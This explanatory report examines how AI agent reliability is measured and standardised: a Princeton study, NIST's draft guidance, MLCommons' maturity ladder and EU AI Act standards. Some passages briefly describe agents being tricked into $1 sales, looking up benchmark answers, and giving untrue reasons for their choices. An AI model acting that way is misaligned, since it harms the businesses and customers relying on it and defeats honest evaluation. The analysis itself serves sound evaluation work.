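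Rephrased instructions caused more trouble than technical faults did. Scores for rephrased instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96, while 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for tool faults. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures well, but the test seems quite mild. The testers injected a fault into 20% of calls. In their published pseudocode, the testing software then retries up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the real program works the same way, only about 2% of calls end in a failure that reaches the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls would then have about a 35% chance of meeting one, so many runs probably never tested the agent's ability to recover.

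On τ-bench, the most common safety violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke the rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But the metric makes violations look milder than the judging model rated them. The judging model's instructions call scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, while the metric counts these scores as medium and gives them half the maximum weight.

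The combined safety score can also hide the difference between rare, severe violations and more frequent, minor ones, which the researchers wanted to expose. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that does maximum harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations, weighted 0.25, in 4% of tasks. Anyone comparing agents should look at frequency and severity separately.

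### How separate are reliability and accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability. In the tracker's table, the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, and the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88.

Part of this connection is built into the Brier score. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task scores 0.43 if it is right 30% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time, although in both cases its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. The overall score can therefore rise when only accuracy has improved, which makes the small gains in reliability look even less impressive.

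But the scale also exaggerates the gap between the two trends. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, and the least accurate agent in the table has the fifth-highest score on that metric. Reliability therefore starts high and has less room to rise. Between the last agent in the table and the first, the shortfall from a perfect score drops from 83 to 25 points for accuracy and from 31 to 13 for reliability. The shortfall shrinks by a factor of 3.3 for accuracy and 2.4 for reliability, so the gap between the trends is smaller on this measure but still present.

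The individual metrics are more convincing than the overall score. One agent with 27.6% accuracy has a combined consistency score of 0.76, and the agent with 80.0% accuracy has 0.77. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

The researchers respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. Accuracy is a good guide to which agents are broadly better, but a company can't use it to judge whether the remaining failures will be predictable.

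### Errors in the benchmarks

Errors in an answer key distort measured calibration as well as measured accuracy. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and is 90% confident on each, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the key wrongly rejects a fifth of the agent's correct answers, its measured success rate falls to 72%, and it appears overconfident by 18 percentage points.

τ-bench had this problem. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks removed, predictability improved for almost every agent. But 26 tasks is a very small sample. For a steady agent with 70% accuracy, it gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when estimating accuracy on airline tasks in general, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce it.

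GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could look up the answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, some file paths contained the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. Princeton University fixed these problems for the final version. Looking up an answer raises accuracy and may also make an agent look more consistent, since the answer will be the same every time.

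Keeping the test data secret is a more general remedy. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data. The programme will expand in four phases, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from a few tasks.

The study's design also limits its findings. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different harness could change the results. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. They did not test deliberate attacks.

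### What Princeton asked NIST to change

In their comment of 31 March, the Princeton University researchers supported the draft's structure but wanted reliability to run through all of it. Their main requests were:

| Part of AI 800-2 | January draft | Requested change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | Focus on capability | List the four reliability dimensions as standard objectives |
| Protocol | Number of attempts is an optional setting | Make repeated runs, changed conditions and confidence scores a basic part of testing |
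| Debugging | Advice on common bugs | Warn that faulty benchmarks can distort reliability more than accuracy |
| Statistics | Separate variation between runs from variation between tasks | Report variation for each task, and the worst outcomes as well as the average |
| Sharing | Transcripts as an emerging practice | Treat transcripts as necessary for evaluating safety |
| Claims | Qualify them | Don't present one run as proof of reliability, and specify whether a person will review the output |

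The request about claims reflects the distinction between systems that help people and systems that replace them. A programmer can use a coding assistant that is right 90% of the time, because someone reviews its suggestions. The same success rate may be unacceptable for an agent that changes a database on its own.

The strongest objection is cost. Testing 14 models on two benchmarks took more than 500 runs, or about 18 per model on each benchmark. NIST notes that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money, and many of these organizations could not afford that much testing.

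Repeating tasks also leaves fewer attempts for new ones. With 1,000 attempts, an evaluator could measure the steady agent's accuracy to within about three percentage points by trying 1,000 tasks once each. Trying 200 tasks five times each would widen the margin to about six points, but only repetition can distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one.

A compromise would be to run 800 tasks once, then repeat 50 of them four more times. The margin of error on accuracy would still be about three points. The steady agent would get the same outcome in all five runs on all 50 repeated tasks, while the erratic agent would do so on only about nine. This test requires only pass/fail scores, so the drafters of P3777, IEEE's benchmark project for agents, could also adopt it.

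Other published comments also asked NIST to broaden the draft. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible and suggested ways to expand it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) proposed making behavioural safety a separate area of evaluation and adding guidance for evaluators whose results will be used in certification. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so objections from companies that would have to pay for more testing may never become public.

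## The MLCommons reliability ladder for agents

Few companies can afford hundreds of test runs on every agent they might buy. MLCommons wants to spread that cost by testing agents on behalf of all buyers, one kind of task at a time. In December 2025 it published a prototype "maturity ladder". An agent has to pass the tests on one rung before anyone pays to test it on the next. MLCommons does not appear to have published a score for any real agent above the bottom rung.

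### Who takes part and who pays

MLCommons is a non-profit business association with more than 125 members, including technology companies and academics. It is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. It publishes its benchmarks without the authorization and ballot that an IEEE standard needs.

Members fund the work. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual dues of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees, plus another $90,000 to join. Smaller companies pay a fifth of that. The price list includes notice of an increase from June 2025, so current dues may be higher. Academics join free and can vote, while large non-profits and government bodies pay as much as large companies but cannot vote. Voting members elect the board, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*.

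The ladder comes from the AI Risk and Reliability working group, which anyone can join without being an MLCommons member. Participants have come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NASA, RAND and Stanford. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* names as chairs Joaquin Vanschoren, an academic in Eindhoven, and Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and the president of MLCommons. The three people who lead the work on agents all have affiliations outside the large AI companies.

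### From four categories to a ladder

MLCommons began its work on agents by asking its community to imagine approving the 2026 launch of an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and to name the evaluations they would need. In May 2025, 34 organizations discussed the question at a summit. A month later, MLCommons announced that contributors from 23 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would develop an open standard for evaluating the reliability of agents. They limited the standard to agents that take few actions in structured settings, and organized it under correctness, safety, security and control.

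McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, turned these categories into levels from R0 to R5. Their examples concern an airline's booking agent:

| Rung | What the agent must show | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 Research Grade | It may be able to do the task | Scores well on an existing research benchmark | Scores badly, or no benchmark exists |
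| R1 Capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances | Books London Heathrow as asked | Books Paris |
| R2 Bounded | It keeps to its supported tasks | Declines to book concert tickets | Tries to book them |
| R3a Confidential | It protects private data | Reveals nothing when a man asks for his ex-girlfriend's flight | Books him on it |
| R3b Controlled | It consults the user and gets consent | Asks about bags that affect the price | Buys without asking |
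| R3c Robust | It copes with unusual or unclear cases | Asks which Portland the customer means | Picks Oregon without comment |
| R4 Secure | It resists attack and misuse | Ignores an order to price first-class tickets at $1 | Sells one for $1 |
| R5 Reliable | It is consistent and helpful | Gives a true reason for a high fare | Blames fuel prices that haven't risen |

An agent that fails one rung is not eligible for the next, except among the three R3 rungs, which testers can work on in parallel. MLCommons builds the tests for a rung only when some agent is ready for them. In the hypothetical results on MLCommons' website, four agents need only 12 tests in total, instead of the 32 they would need if each took all eight.

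### How MLCommons gathers the evidence

At R0, the evidence comes from other researchers' published benchmarks. For three customer-service tasks, McGregor and colleagues looked at how often leading agents pass four runs in a row. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run would do this only 66% of the time. They concluded that no agent was ready for R1 in airline booking, retail orders or telephone support. In a fourth task, running a simulated vending-machine business, performance "may have" been good enough for R1.

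MLCommons treats a low score on a research benchmark as strong evidence that an agent isn't ready, and a high score only as a reason to test further, since the agent might have exploited a quirk of the benchmark. This is mostly sensible, but a low score is informative only if the answer key is right. The airline results come from τ-bench's public leaderboard. If they include the 24 of 50 tasks with known errors, and those errors cause correct work to be marked as a failure, even a perfect agent would score only 52%. Errors in a research benchmark could therefore keep a good agent off the ladder.

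From R1 upwards, MLCommons and its partners plan to write their own "product benchmarks", designed to inform purchases rather than research. McGregor and colleagues knew of no suitable benchmark for ten of the ladder's 15 principles above R0.

The ladder also has no pass mark for any rung, and an agent's readiness to leave R0 is judged "qualitatively". The imaginary advertisements include success rates of 99.9%, but in the fictional results an agent moves on from R1 with 90%. Over 10,000 repetitions of a task, those rates would mean ten failures and 1,000 failures respectively.

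On the top rung, "reliable" has a much looser meaning than ISO/IEC give it. It is a catch-all for properties the lower rungs leave out, including loyalty to the company that deploys the agent. In the example, a customer is willing to buy a premium ticket but would accept basic economy. The agent passes if it books premium and fails if it books economy. An airline may well want this, but a customer who saw the word "Reliable" would probably expect something else.

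R5 also comes closest to testing reasoning, because the agent has to explain its actions truthfully. If it says it chose the cheapest flight, that flight must be the cheapest. A tester can check this against the fares, which is an advantage over grading a chain of thought. But the agent could pass by citing a true fact that had nothing to do with its choice.

### A refund agent on the ladder

An online clothes shop might want an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to €200. The shop, the agent and its results are invented for illustration.

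At R0, the agent takes the retail part of τ-bench, a simulated shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It must follow rules such as allowing only one return or modification per order. It passes 95% of the tasks four times in a row, and MLCommons decides that a product benchmark is worth building.

R1 covers ordinary requests. For example, if a customer returns a €40 jumper on time, the agent should refund €40. It handles 990 of 1,000 such requests correctly. At R2, it politely declines to write a customer's CV.

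For R3a, a tester asks whether a neighbour has returned the same coat. The agent should not even confirm that the neighbour is a customer. Other bodies have begun to produce useful evidence here. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested agents for data leaks in 12 realistic tasks, including customer support, with no attacker involved.

For R3b, the agent should ask whether the customer wants an exchange or a refund before it sends any money. The ladder is less clear about the shop's own control. McGregor and colleagues count every agent in their fictional car dealership as controlled because a manager must approve each sale. A shop could presumably satisfy much of this rung with a similar approval step outside the agent.

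At R3c, the payment system times out just after the agent requests a refund. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. It should first check whether the original payment went through, and ask a person if it can't tell. The agent gets 81% of such unusual cases right, which MLCommons considers too low for R4.

If the shop receives 2,000 refund requests a week and 100 of them are unusual, it should expect about 19 mistakes among the ordinary requests and another 19 among the unusual ones. Sending the unusual requests to staff would halve the number of mistakes, but someone or something has to recognize those requests first. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence is often a poor guide to when they will fail, so a simple program that flags every timeout would be a better start.

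On the ladder, the agent is now "not eligible" for R4, which means that nobody has tested whether it can withstand an attack. A hurried buyer could read this as a middling result, but customers can attack the agent from the first day. One of the cases that inspired the ladder's examples was a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. If a message that tricked the agent into paying €200 spread online and 500 people used it, the shop would lose €100,000.

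McGregor and colleagues test security late because agents that fail the lower rungs are rarely secure. This order saves money on testing, but a shop doesn't face the risks in the same order. Until the agent has passed R4, the shop should either cap the total the agent can refund in a day or have it prepare refunds for staff to approve.

If the agent reached R5, testers would check that customers with the same claim got the same answer, regardless of sex, and that the agent gave true reasons for refusals. The shop would still need to run its own tests, because MLCommons intends the ladder to help buyers choose a few candidates, which each buyer then tries with its own policies and software.

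### What has changed since December 2025

The version MLCommons posted in February 2026 has the same title and date as the original, so a citation is ambiguous unless it specifies the version. In the new version, McGregor and colleagues call the ladder a "progressive evaluation framework" instead of a collection of benchmarks, which is more accurate because most of the benchmarks don't exist. They also add a principle for R0 on allowing scientific inquiry and list six more authors, including employees of Google, Intel and Meta, but the findings are the same.

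That month, MLCommons (2026) also announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to take practice tests and then an official one, and a "risk label" will summarize the results for non-specialists. The announcement covers AI systems in general and doesn't mention the ladder.

No later version of the ladder seems to have appeared. In September 2026, the list of benchmarks on MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* had none for the reliability of agents. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) describes a test that MLCommons added to MLPerf in July, but it measures how efficiently computing systems run agents, not their reliability. "Inference" in the title means running a trained model, not reasoning.

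McGregor and colleagues expected agents to move beyond R0 soon, and models have improved a great deal since. Inconsistency may still hold them back. On ShellBench, a separate benchmark of everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical runs on less than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, the tested systems recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

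### Tests written by the companies that take them

The MLCommons consortium moved quickly, going from a summit to a prototype in seven months. IEEE approved P3777, its own benchmark project for agents, nine days after the date on the ladder and has published only its scope. This comparison slightly overstates MLCommons's progress, because a framework is much easier to write than the tests it calls for, and ten months later those tests are still missing.

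MLCommons describes its work as a complement to formal standards. ISO and similar bodies set broad objectives by consensus, and a benchmarking organization turns those objectives into metrics it can update as AI changes. This division of labour is reasonable because test questions go out of date quickly.

The same article compares AI benchmarks to the New Car Assessment Program, whose crash ratings helped make five-star cars common. In the United States, a government agency runs that programme, whereas companies that sell AI agents help fund and write the MLCommons tests. For example, a Google engineer is president of the consortium and co-chairs the working group, and Google backs the assurance programme.

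Competing companies that develop a test together will probably stop each other from rigging it in favour of one product, but they have less reason to object to a pass mark that suits them all. Open meetings, free votes for academics and leaders from outside the big companies help, but *Get Involved* mentions nothing like IEEE's rule that no interest group may make up more than a third of a ballot. MLCommons could reduce much of this risk by publishing each pass mark, with reasons, before it tests any product.

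Developers can also train an agent for a test. In the fictional results, InventoryAI's developer tuned it to a public benchmark, where it scores 95%, 12 points more than the model it is based on. At R1, where the questions are new, it scores 54%, only three points more than that model.

MLCommons' main defence is to keep the test questions secret. Developers will know which tasks an agent has to do, but will see the questions only for limited purposes, such as fixing a faulty connection. For general-purpose agents, MLCommons may also hide whole areas of work. A developer might know that its agent will be tested on customer service but not that the tests involve airlines, so a good score would be evidence about customer service in general. MLCommons also plans to replace the questions periodically.

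Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find, however. Outsiders could audit τ-bench because its tasks were public. A private benchmark with as many errors might mislead buyers for years, and consortium members would be best placed to notice. MLCommons has at least invited scrutiny of its methods. According to MLCommons' *Resources*, participants in the working group have helped researchers at the UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organization, develop a benchmark for the reliability of benchmarks. MLCommons could also make errors easier to find by releasing old questions once it has replaced them.

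No formal standards body appears to have adopted the ladder. Other MLCommons work has received more recognition. According to the consortium, two documents in ISO/IEC's series on testing AI, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardized testing. MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark, where it could bring in lessons from the ladder and people who don't sell agents could question them.

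## How the standards are adopted: law, certification and purchasing

MLCommons' ladder, IEEE 7009, the ISO/IEC robustness series and NIST's guidance are all voluntary until someone with power over a company insists on them. Legislators can give legal advantages to companies that follow a standard, customers can require it in contracts, and insurers can make it a condition of cover. American fire insurers did something similar for electrical equipment in the 1890s, when they helped fund the testing laboratory that became UL.

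The European Union is the main example of AI standards being adopted through law. So far, its law gives special status to only one AI standard, which covers how companies manage their work rather than how well their systems perform.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it consistently throughout their life. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under Article 15, this can be achieved through back-up and fail-safe plans, which IEEE 7009 also covers.

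The article gives no figures, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from it whether 90% accuracy is appropriate. The word "consistently" is also ambiguous. An agent that succeeds on a random 70% of its attempts every year is consistent over time but not from one attempt to the next. Providers need a technical standard to answer such questions.

Many agents will never have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal briefing, describes two groups of these systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Neither group includes agents that schedule meetings, handle a shop's refunds or pay supplier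 invoices, even though an invoice agent could make a serious error such as paying €48,000 instead of €4,800.

### Presumption of conformity

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the procedure for giving a standard legal effect starts when the Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI (the European telecommunications standards institute) to write one for particular legal requirements. For AI, CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't take part in drafting. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

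Citation creates a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a provider following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A provider that uses its own method must justify it. Under *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (ai-act-law.eu), the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

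EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to reach this point. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

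With EN 18286, a provider can now show that it has sound procedures for deciding how to test its system, but it still has no harmonised standard for the accuracy or robustness tests themselves. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for reliability, in saying that "This standard changes everything".

### Where the accuracy and robustness drafts stand

The number prEN 18229-2 now appears to belong to a European draft standard on transparency ("pr" marks a draft), but anyone looking for the draft on accuracy and robustness will probably find that number first.

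| Document | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest recorded status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | 13 | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | German project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | German project begun on 4 August 2026 |
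| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |

Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness when the German standards body opened a project for it in May 2025 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). The draft completed an early comment round in January 2026 and the committee stage in May, according to the Serbian standards body's record (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*). In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and included no part for accuracy or robustness (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

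The two subjects reappeared in August, when DIN opened projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. The titles and dates suggest that JTC 21 split the old Part 2, although none of these records gives a reason. DIN still lists the new Part 2 draft under its old title, with an abstract about transparency, so a buyer could easily order the wrong document.

The new parts may come too late for the first companies that need them. The draft of Part 2 was published about 16 months after the later of the two start dates DIN recorded. At that pace, drafts of Parts 4 and 5 would be published in December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin. JTC 21 would still have to complete the standards, and the Commission would have to review them, which took about three months for EN 18286. The committee could move faster if it reuses text from the old Part 2, which experts have already commented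 on.

The content of the new parts is less clear than their timetable. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organizations in any sector. A single threshold could hardly suit both exam marking and border checks, so the drafters will probably let providers choose and justify their own, as ISO/IEC do in their draft on statistical robustness tests.

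Work on a standard for cybersecurity, the third subject of Article 15, is further along. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft covers inputs designed to make a model fail, which are also a robustness problem.

### Why the law had to wait

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In 2024, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre had already reported that committee members often struggled to agree on which new documents to write and what they should cover.

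The committee also seems to have needed more specialists. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, published a call for volunteers titled *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, which invited experts in either subject to join JTC 21 and help write the requirements.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that these included fewer stages before publication and a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that had no chance to object to a clause is more likely to fight it later.

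*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready. Without a harmonised standard, a provider would still have to meet Article 15 and make its own case that it had done so.

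Some systems will avoid the duties for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a supplier replaces an agent's underlying language model every few months, whether the Act covers that agent depends largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, also complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It had already questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for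 AI* (2026). Openness matters more here than in an ordinary standards committee because the presumption gives the committee's text some of the force of law.

### Agents in the European drafts

The public abstracts of the accuracy and robustness drafts don't mention agents. The Luxembourg data sheet lists separate drafts on evaluating computer vision and language processing, but no draft it lists has "agent" in the title. The full texts may contain clauses that apply to agents.

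The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk deal with agents more directly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, they treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and they apply the same principle to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An employer's supplier therefore couldn't avoid the Act by having one agent read applications, a second score them and a third draw up the shortlist.

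This helps with reliability because errors compound along the chain, so a provider that declared 95% accuracy for each agent would make the whole system look more accurate than it is. But the guidelines are a draft about classification and leave open how to test the combined system, which the accuracy standard could specify.

General-purpose models, which most of these agents rely on, have their own chapter in the Act. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

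### Why an IEEE standard does not count by itself

IEEE 7009 and the two IEEE robustness standards can't create a presumption of conformity by themselves, because only the three recognized European organizations can write harmonised standards, and IEEE is not one of them.

An international text can still become a European standard. CEN has an agreement with ISO that lets it refer to ISO standards or adopt them in full. JTC 21's remit also includes considering documents from "other relevant organisations", so it could consider an IEEE standard too. The Commission would still have to check the resulting European standard against the Act before citing it.

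That check can be an obstacle. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organizations, was an obvious candidate for quality management. But the European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions didn't match the AI Act's, and requested a new standard, which became EN 18286. An IEEE standard would probably have the same difficulty, because its drafters had no reason to follow the wording of a European law.

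A provider can still use IEEE 7009 as evidence. A maker of robots that fall under the Act, for instance, could use the standard to organize its fail-safe plan and show the records to an inspector. The records might well help its case, but the inspector could still find the plan inadequate without first having to overcome a legal presumption.

### Certification at IEEE

In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product or organization meets a standard. IEEE's best-known programme for assessing AI in this way is CertifAIEd, which IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* describes as a certification programme for assessing ethics. IEEE trains people to apply the programme's criteria, and this training is one step towards becoming an authorized assessor.

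IEEE has organized the criteria under four headings: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. There is no heading for reliability, although some of the criteria may relate to it. For example, an assessor who asks who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes may also learn how many it makes. But a chatbot could be open about its limits, protect its users' data and still answer one question in ten incorrectly.

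IEEE SA says the certificate and mark demonstrate "the organization's effort" to deliver a more trustworthy system. A buyer who wants to know how often the system fails needs separate evidence, such as test results.

P8000.1 could eventually provide a broader check, as its criteria include robustness and safety. IEEE approved a modified authorization for it on 12 September 2025, and the working group approved a first version of the draft on 22 April 2026. The draft still needs a ballot and the board's approval. The main thing to check in the finished text is whether it sets a minimum score for each property, because an average could hide a very poor result for robustness.

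### Purchasing

A buyer can require a supplier to meet a standard at any time, even for systems that the AI Act doesn't classify as high-risk. This may be the most realistic route for the invoice agent. IEEE 3119-2025 is a standard for public bodies that buy AI and automated decision systems. IEEE SA also offers a training course on "responsible procurement", which covers processes for reducing risk when buying AI tools, and planned a workshop in Melbourne for September 2026 on ethical design, supplier risk and CertifAIEd. IEEE SA describes both as being about how to buy responsibly, and doesn't mention a particular level of reliability in either description.

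Buyers therefore have to set the required level of performance themselves. If a town council asks for email-sorting software "tested under IEEE 3168", a supplier may be able to comply even with poor test results, so the council should also specify the largest drop in accuracy it will accept.

A contract for an agent should also name the edition of the standard and the version of the agent that the supplier tested, and require new tests when the supplier changes the model, tools or permissions. It should specify what happens after a failed test. Without a right to withhold payment or leave the contract, the council might learn that the software was unreliable and still have to use it.

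Small buyers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. A shop with ten employees can't require a large AI company to run 299 trials on its refund requests. It could buy jointly with other shops, or look for a supplier that publishes suitable results.

### Evidence of use

In December 2023, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of robustness tests for neural networks, without changes, according to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). The report gives background on test methods rather than requirements, and its adoption doesn't show that any company has used those methods to test a network.

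IEEE SA's main page for autonomous systems gives no example of a company that has applied IEEE 7009. More than two years after publication, the page still lists the standard as "P7009", as if it were an unfinished project. A company could be using it privately, since safety files and contracts are often confidential. Stronger evidence of adoption would be a tender or certificate that cites the standard by number, along with records of what the supplier changed as a result.

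There is better evidence that companies pay attention when a standard has legal consequences. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organizations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and Helsing, about how they were dealing with the planned European standards. That was 19 months before the Commission cited the first of those standards. The sample consisted of leading organizations, so it is weak evidence of how an average company prepares.

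### Better practice or better paperwork

The case for standards is that they can improve practice before the law requires it. Providers could start using EN 18286 in July 2026, almost 17 months before the first high-risk duties apply. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, helped write it. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard's supporters argue that it translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". This helps because an inspector can check whether a company tested its software before release far more easily than whether it took "appropriate" care.

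The same feature makes it possible for a company to comply formally while its system performs poorly. A company could write a thorough procedure for accuracy testing, set a target of 80%, reach 81% and file the result. Its quality management system might satisfy EN 18286 even if its software rejected thousands of qualified applicants. Article 15 would still apply, but until there is a standard for accuracy, an authority would have to argue about what level was appropriate. For most Annex III systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to review the file before the system goes on sale.

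Outside inspection can fail when a company deceives the inspectors. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone for years, while a German inspection body certified its quality system under EU law. The company hid the silicone from the inspectors, and French authorities stopped sales only in 2010. An AI provider might find it easier to cheat, because it could show the assessor one version of a model and give customers another.

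The paperwork still has some use. If the company with the 80% target has to record who chose it and why, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use that record. A written target is also harder to lower quietly after a bad result. But records are much more convincing when an outsider can compare them with the product. An authority or a large customer could do this for an AI system by running new test cases, without notice, on the version in use.
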